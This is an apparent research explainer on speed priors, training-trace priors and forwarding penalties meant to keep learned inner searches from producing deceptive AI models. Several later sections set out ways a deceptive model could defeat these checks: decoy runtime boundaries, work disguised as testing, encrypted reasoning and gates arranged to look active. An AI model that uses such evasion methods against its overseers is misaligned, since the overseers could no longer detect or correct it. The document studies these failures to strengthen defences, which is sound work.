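Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes how much weight a prior puts on speed, and F maps that weight to the weight used by the search the prior selects. A prior with weight 0 selects a search that uses a higher weight, and a prior with weight 1 selects one that uses a lower weight. If F were continuous, a prior with some weight in between would have to select a search that uses the same weight.

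But the best search can change abruptly as the outer prior's weight changes. Suppose there are only two searches. One uses a weight of 0.7 and is best whenever the outer weight is below 0.5, while the other uses 0.3 and is best otherwise. An outer weight of 0.3 then selects the search that uses 0.7, and an outer weight of 0.7 selects the one that uses 0.3, so no outer weight selects a search that uses the same weight.

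Lucassen expects jumps like this because F depends on the single highest-scoring search, and a small change in the prior can make a very different search score highest. Fixed-point theorems for continuous maps therefore don't apply. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* mentions Tarski's theorem, which relies on an ordering instead, but finds no clear way to apply it to searches. Lucassen would also accept something weaker than an exact fixed point, such as a region that priors approach when one applies F repeatedly.

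A fixed point might not help against deception, because a prior close to Levin's cost could satisfy the condition and still penalize ten steps of deceptive reasoning by only a tiny fraction of a bit.

### Passing the precaution on

Christiano accepted Hubinger's counterexample but didn't think it should deter researchers from penalizing computation. Suppose designers have a "safe" search, which heavily penalizes computation in one part of the model, performs as well as an ordinary search and never produces deception. They use it to find a model M. In the counterexample, M then runs an ordinary, unsafe search of its own, finds a model X that does well on a small set of examples, and uses X to make a forecast.

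Someone evaluating M can't check a forecast about the distant future. The best available evidence is that X, which did well on the examples, made the forecast. M could instead have used the safe search to find a model X* that also does well on the examples. An evaluator who understands the reasons for safe search will trust X* over X wherever their forecasts differ, so the evaluation rewards M for searching safely. Christiano's principle is that when a model's internal work carries an alignment risk, the model should take the same precautions as its designers.

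He called it "totally unclear" whether designers could apply a speed penalty recursively in this way. The proposal assumes a search that is both safe and competitive, and finding one is a large part of the problem. The evaluator must also identify which search M used. If the search happens inside M's weights, the evaluation may reward M just for appearing to have searched safely.

Carauleanu suggested a mechanism that needs no evaluator. If the training loss penalizes computation, gradient descent can adjust every weight that affects runtime, including those that carry out the inner search. The penalty might then constrain both the search and the program it finds.

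How strongly a penalty on total runtime favors a faster found program depends on that program's share of the runtime, which was under 0.1% in the earlier search through 1,000 candidates. Gradient descent should still shorten the final run if doing so makes nothing else worse. But when finding a faster program takes a longer search, the same penalty pushes towards the slower program.

### Running programs side by side

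Lucassen's first attempt, with Pranav Gade, assumed that every inner search works by dovetailing. Such a search takes programs in order of length, starting with the shortest. In each round it adds the next program to those already running, then runs each for one more step. It returns the first program that halts with a perfect score on the training data. The grid shows the round in which each program takes each step.

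| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Program 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Step 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If program 2 solves the task in four steps and program 4 solves it in one, the search returns program 4, which finishes in round 4 instead of round 5. In general it picks the program with the lowest sum of runtime and position on the list. Because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, position grows exponentially with length. The search therefore minimizes roughly

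a × runtime + b × 2^length,

where a and b depend on how many programs it adds per round and how many steps it gives each one.

A search of this kind can favour fast programs if it adds enough programs per round. The earlier example compared a 10-bit program that takes 2,000 steps with a 20-bit program that takes 200. If the search adds one program per round, the slow program finishes within 4,045 rounds, while the fast one takes over a million. If the search adds 10,000 programs per round, the slow program still takes at least 2,000 rounds, but the fast one finishes within 409.

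But an outer speed prior would not select the second version, because that version takes at least 460 million steps in total to return the fast program. The first version takes at most about 8 million to return the slow one.

The total number of steps is the area of the triangle the search has covered in the grid. The smallest triangle that includes step *t* of program number *p* has an area of 2*pt*. For a program of *l* bits, *p* is about 2^*l*, so the base-2 logarithm of this area is roughly *l* + log₂ *t* + 1, which is one more than Levin's cost. So if training tunes the search to a task, pressure on the search's total runtime favours finding the program with the lowest Levin cost, however heavily the outer prior penalizes each step.

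Penalizing the search's description length as well makes its behaviour change more abruptly. Storing the ratio a : b in lowest terms takes about log₂ a + log₂ b bits, so 50 : 100, which reduces to 1 : 2, takes one bit, but 49 : 100 takes about 12. The programs that solve a task are also scattered over the grid, so changing the ratio often has no effect until the search suddenly returns a different program. If the found program also searches, the available solutions may change again at the next level.

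Lucassen did not reach a general conclusion about whether dovetailing searches can pass a prior on to the programs they find. He also doubted that a strong speed prior would select such searches, since it should favour better-informed ones. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* also predicts that dovetailing will be rare, because switching between programs takes time and memory.

### Circuits that cannot reuse results

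In Hubinger's counterexample, the same gates serve many tasks. Lucassen's next proposal prevents this by letting each gate send its output to only one place, though any number of gates may read the original inputs. The circuit is then a tree whose branches share no gates.

Such a circuit needs a separate branch for each task it has to solve. If a branch is larger than the smallest tree for its task, replacing it with that tree makes the whole circuit smaller. The smallest circuit therefore uses the smallest tree for every task, so the penalty forwards from the set of tasks to each task in it. Christiano's argument for deleting gates also works again, because removing gates from one branch doesn't affect any other task. Lucassen offers this as a sketch, not a formal proof.

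The drawback is that a tree must recompute a result for each use. The usual circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers has 157 gates and uses each carry twice, once for the current digit of the sum and once for the next carry. Recomputing the carries for every digit raises the total to 2,079 gates.

Writing a circuit as a tree adds far more gates when steps repeat. In the 20-bit function that flips bits in one half of a string and then swaps the halves, each repetition takes 20 gates in an ordinary circuit. Twelve repetitions take at most 240 gates in that circuit, but 19,600 as a tree. A lookup table of 1,000 training strings takes about 10,000 gates and is already a tree, since each string has its own gates. The table is therefore smaller than the tree for the computation after only 12 repetitions, but it takes about 500 repetitions for the ordinary circuit to outgrow the table.

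Lucassen concluded that the tree restriction probably prevents all generalization, but listed this as an open question. He also suggested running the selected program with cached results while penalizing it as if nothing were cached. That would reduce the computation needed to run the program, but the prior would still favour the table.

### A discount on testing

The found program's final run, f\*, is only a small part of a search's total computation, n(m + f + l) + f\*, so Lucassen's third proposal reduces how much testing candidates adds to that total. Developers give the model a tool that runs a program on a training set they have chosen and returns a single score for the whole set. The prior gives the tool's computation less weight than other computation.

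Using the tool must carry some penalty, because otherwise a candidate could run another search inside it unpenalized. Lucassen therefore applies the discount again at each level of nesting. The tool returns only one score for a large set, to stop the model from also using it for the final run.

With a discount of 1,000, testing and scoring a candidate counts as 0.21 steps instead of 210. The table compares the search that tries 1,000 candidates and finds a 200-step program with the one that tries 500 and finds a 2,000-step program.

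| Discount | Steps to generate a candidate | Total with the fast program | Total with the slow program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 260,200 | 132,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,410 | 27,105 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,410 | 2,605 |

The discount changes the outcome only if generating a candidate takes fewer than about 3.4 steps. Otherwise the time spent generating candidates dominates. Lucassen points out that this may be worse than having no discount, because counting testing time in full at least favours candidates that are fast on average. Without that pressure, the prior favours candidates that are fast to generate, which are probably simple ones.

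The model could also disguise other work as testing. Suppose it needs the yes-or-no result of a 10,000-step calculation. It could submit a program that performs the calculation and then answers the training questions correctly only if the result is "yes", so the model could infer the result from the score. Even if the tool repeats the calculation for 100 training questions, the discounted total is 1,000 steps, compared with 10,000 if the model did the calculation itself. Lucassen expects this kind of misuse to be obvious unless the model also hides it.

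The developers also have to supply suitable training sets. They can do this when they have built the task from known parts, as in Hubinger's merged task, but they can't tell from a natural task which smaller problems would be useful for the model to solve separately.

### Handing over the program

Lucassen's fourth proposal makes the search explicit. The model has two outputs, or heads. The first indicates whether the model is answering directly or outputting a program, and the second contains the answer or the program. If the model outputs a program, the developers run it on the original problem, and it can likewise either answer or output another program. This continues until some program answers directly. The prior then penalizes the whole chain only for the runtime of that last program.

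If a model outputs the program its search finds, the speed penalty counts only the steps in that program's final run, rather than the search steps as well. In the example, this reduces the count for the fast program from 260,200 steps to 200. The count for the slow program is now 2,000, so the prior favours the fast program however long it took to find.

The difficulty is deciding how much information about the problem to give the model when it writes the program. If the model gets the full problem, it can solve it without penalty and write a program that just prints the answer. Any deceptive reasoning then happens while the model is writing the program, and the prior doesn't penalize that computation. If the model gets no information about the problem, it can't tailor a program to it, so there is no point in having it search. Lucassen did not find a suitable amount of information in between.

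For a task that comes with labelled examples, the developers could show the model the examples but withhold the question until it has written its program. In the earlier task with four labelled strings, the model would not see the fifth string until then. But with only 16 possible strings, it could work out all the answers without penalty and output a lookup table. Longer strings make a complete table impractical, though the unpenalised search may still favour large tables that cover the likely questions.

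Another problem is that nothing limits the length or runtime of the earlier programs in the chain. Lucassen considered putting a weak penalty on them, but even a weak penalty might favour a search with few candidates, none of them fast. This leaves a weaker version of the forwarding problem. The earlier searches must never exclude the fastest programs from the next level, but they don't need to rank programs by speed, because the strong penalty on the last program can select the fast ones. Lucassen thought this version might be easier to solve, but did not solve it.

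### Slack in every part

Average-case and worst-case penalties leave room for deception in different places, which Lucassen illustrates with circuit size and circuit depth. A penalty on depth constrains only the longest path. If one circuit solves four tasks whose shallowest solutions have depths of 100, 20, 20 and 20, the parts that solve the last three tasks can each use 80 extra levels for anything without increasing the penalty.

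A penalty on circuit size depends only on the total number of gates, so one part can have 1,000 more gates than its task requires if this saves 1,001 elsewhere. Sharing general-purpose gates can have this effect. Lucassen objects that even a small local excess may be enough for deception, and that a single deceptive part could cause an irreversible error. Forwarding in a circuit would require a separate limit on every subcircuit. The tree restriction achieves this but rules out reuse.

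### Training on partial solutions

An appendix to *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* describes a failed attempt to solve the problem by choosing the training data. The model sometimes gets only a full task, and sometimes also gets the beginning of a solution to finish. With a maze, for example, the developers might draw part of the route. The hope is that the model learns fast methods for these smaller problems and later combines them, instead of searching for a method each time.

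Some problems can't be divided in this way, and the fastest solution to a whole problem need not consist of the fastest solutions to its parts. The model might also use its fast methods only when it sees a partial solution, and otherwise search as before. On unfamiliar problems, it may have no suitable fast method.

### Stopping just before the last program

The main proposal in *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, published in December 2022, is to try to measure the found program's runtime directly. The goal is to penalize the runtime of the last program the model runs, however many levels of search come before it. For a model that doesn't search, this should reduce to an ordinary penalty on the whole runtime.

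Suppose a model M takes 260,200 steps on a task and spends the last 200 running the program it selected. If developers could make a version M′ that carries out the same search but stops just before this last program, M′ would take 260,000 steps. The difference is the runtime of the found program. The training loss then becomes

L(M) + S(M, M′),

where L is the ordinary loss and S penalizes the difference in runtime. For the search that takes 132,000 steps and ends with a slow program, the difference is 2,000, so the penalty favours the fast program.

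The proposal relies on the model's own record of its search. Training is paused, and a copy of M, called M′, is retrained on a single task. M′ must still give a good answer, but one that differs from M's, and it must not run for longer than M did. The intended result is that M′ stops early and returns the best answer it had before the last program finished. Interpretability tools that could read the search directly would make M′ unnecessary, but they would probably also be good enough to detect deception.

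These requirements don't locate the start of the last program, because the copy could run all but one step of it. The developers therefore retrain more copies, cutting the runtime by 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on. As long as the cut falls within the last program, the copy should give the same earlier answer. Once the cut goes past the program's start, the answer should change again. In the example, a cut of 128 steps is too short and a cut of 256 is too long, and trying values between them narrows the cut down to 200 steps.

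If the model doesn't search, it has no earlier answer to fall back on, so the copies return useless output at every cut. The measured runtime is then that of the whole model, as intended.

The proposal requires about log₂(T) + 1 retrained copies, where T is the last program's runtime. A program of 200 steps needs about nine, and finding the exact point takes roughly nine more. The procedure has to be repeated for every task at every training step, so at nine copies per task, a step with 32 tasks takes 288 retraining runs. The proposal is explicitly theoretical and is not presented as competitive.

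### How the measurement can fail

The method works only if retraining leaves the search unchanged apart from its ending. According to the proposal, this should be possible because a network has far more adjustable weights than a single task has bits. Lucassen, who reviewed a draft, doubted that training would find such a change, since the penalties jump abruptly and the copy may satisfy them by searching in some other way.

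He also noted that the answer may not change at the right point. A search that stores its best answer so far may have found it several programs earlier. Cutting into the program before the last one then doesn't change the output, so the measured runtime is too long. The measured runtime can also be too short if the last program adds up many partial results. Stopping it earlier changes the answer repeatedly, so the first change may come long before the cut reaches the program's beginning.

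Dovetailing makes the measurement almost meaningless. If 1,000 programs take turns, removing 2,000 steps takes about two from each instead of removing the last program. Parallel search causes a similar problem, and a model that makes random choices may search differently on each run.

A deceptive program could exploit the method by doing its planning and solving the task in one long stretch of computation, then using a short final stretch to return the answer. If the copies fall back on an earlier answer at the boundary between the two, the developers mistake the final stretch for the entire found program. A program of 2,200 steps could then receive a penalty for only 200. It could also pad the final stretch to match the runtime of the fastest honest solution, so that the measurement looks plausible.

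The proposal suggests choosing the cuts at random, since the program has to fix its decoy boundary in advance. Testing many different cuts might confuse the program about whether it is in the main training process or a retrained copy, and lead it to reveal a second decoy. But this would put the developers in a contest with a model that may already be deceptive, which the proposal describes as a bad position even with theoretical guarantees.

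### The hardness of finding small circuits

*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* also considers whether a fully successful speed prior would have implausibly strong consequences. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, given the complete table of a function's outputs and a number *s*, whether a circuit with at most *s* gates computes the function. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and private-key cryptography needs them. The survey cites a 2020 result by Santhanam that, if the Universality Conjecture is true, one-way functions exist exactly when the circuit problem is hard on average for certain values of *s*.

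The survey concludes that the following claims can't all be true:

- Training a network takes polynomial time.
- Developers can impose a forwarding penalty on circuit size in polynomial time.
- The penalty works, so that training really finds the smallest circuits.
- Private-key cryptography is possible.
- The Universality Conjecture is true.

If the first three claims held, training would solve the circuit problem efficiently, and the last two claims could not both be true. The contradiction disappears if the prior fails to forward, because the found programs then need not be minimal.

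This argument applies only to finding the exact smallest circuit for functions in general. No practical training method finds exact minima, with or without an inner search, and the hard cases may never come up in ordinary tasks. The argument doesn't rule out a method that gets close to the smallest circuit. How close the method must get to exclude deception depends on how much extra computation deception needs. In Carlsmith's example this is 0.1% of the total, so a method that comes within 10% of the minimum would leave plenty of room for it.

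A model could also use cryptography to hide its reasoning. According to the survey, known ways of computing on encrypted data slow a program down by more than a factor of 100, so even a moderately effective speed prior should prevent this, whether or not it forwards. That seems too optimistic for a found program, because slowing the 200-step program by a factor of 100 adds only 19,800 steps to a search of 260,200, or 7.6%. If finding an unencrypted program requires testing 77 more candidates, the speed prior favours the encrypted one.

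### Gates that never change

Another approach is based on which parts of a circuit are exercised during training, rather than how long they take to run. *Training Trace Priors* starts from the idea that a deceptive model contains machinery for deciding when to defect, and that this machinery stays inactive during training. A gate that computes "defect now" would output 0 on every training input. The prior therefore penalizes gates whose output rarely changes during training.

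In its simplest form, the prior's weight is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j) ln pᵢ(j)),

where pᵢ(j) is the share of training inputs on which gate *i* outputs *j*, either 0 or 1. A gate that outputs each value half the time doubles a circuit's weight, and a constant gate leaves it unchanged. Since adding balanced gates raises the weight without limit, the formula has to be combined with another prior, such as one on circuit size.

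This version also penalizes useful gates that respond to rare inputs. If 1% of the training images are dogs, a gate that activates only for dogs raises the weight by just 6%. The post therefore proposes instead that every gate must output each value at least *q* times over the last *N* inputs. With 10,000 images and *q* set to 100, the dog gate passes.

A circuit-size penalty already does part of what the trace prior does, because it replaces gates that never change in training with constants. Even the deceptive circuit in Hubinger's argument therefore has no such gates. The trace prior adds only the requirement that each output occur more than once.

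The trace prior's most serious weakness, which the post itself points out, is that a circuit can evaluate the decision to defect in different places on different inputs, so that every gate involved also does other work and changes its output often. A learned search does this naturally, because it runs whatever program it finds on general-purpose gates. Under the trace prior, those gates then count as thoroughly used in training, whatever the found program does with them.

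In the comments, one reader described a network with two mirrored halves, in which each gate always has the opposite output from its partner in the other half. The network picks at random which half does the real computation, so every gate is active exactly half the time, whatever the network computes. The post's author replied that a size penalty would discourage this construction because it doubles the circuit, but worried that subtler versions might need only a few extra gates. The author thought the known trace priors provide only "a few bits of optimization pressure" against deception.

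Looking at several gates together makes hiding harder but quickly becomes impractical. A million training inputs are enough to estimate the joint behaviour of about 19 gates, which have 2^19, or about 524,000, possible combinations of outputs. But a circuit of 10,000 gates contains about 8 × 10^58 sets of 19. Checking only pairs reduces the number of sets to about 50 million. This would expose the mirrored network, but not a decision that moves around the circuit.

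Applying the idea to neural networks raises another difficulty, because a newly initialized network breaks the rule in many places before it has learned anything. The same commenter argued that training would first have to find some scrambled arrangement that satisfies the penalty, and that honest and deceptive networks would both have to do this before learning began. Another reader pointed out that deception may not need parts that stay dormant during training. A network that has learned to add single digits can use the same method on larger numbers, and a deceptive model might likewise use the parts it used in training to behave badly on new inputs.

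The trace prior might influence what a learned search looks for. Its author suspected that, unlike a speed prior, it favours searches that look through complex programs, because a short program doesn't use all the wires that carry programs, and unused wires tend to stay constant. The author thought complex programs were only slightly safer, since they have room for the intended goal but there is no particular reason to expect them to contain it.

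### Work since 2022

No published work since 2022 appears to address forwarding directly, whether by proving that a fixed point exists, testing one of Lucassen's constructions or trying the stopping-point method on a trained network. Developers now apply speed pressure mainly through a length penalty on written reasoning, which usually penalizes every token equally, whether the model is comparing approaches or carrying out the one it has chosen. Written reasoning exposes part of the search, so separating these two activities would be easier there than inside a network's weights. A penalty that separated them would still miss any search within a single pass through the network.
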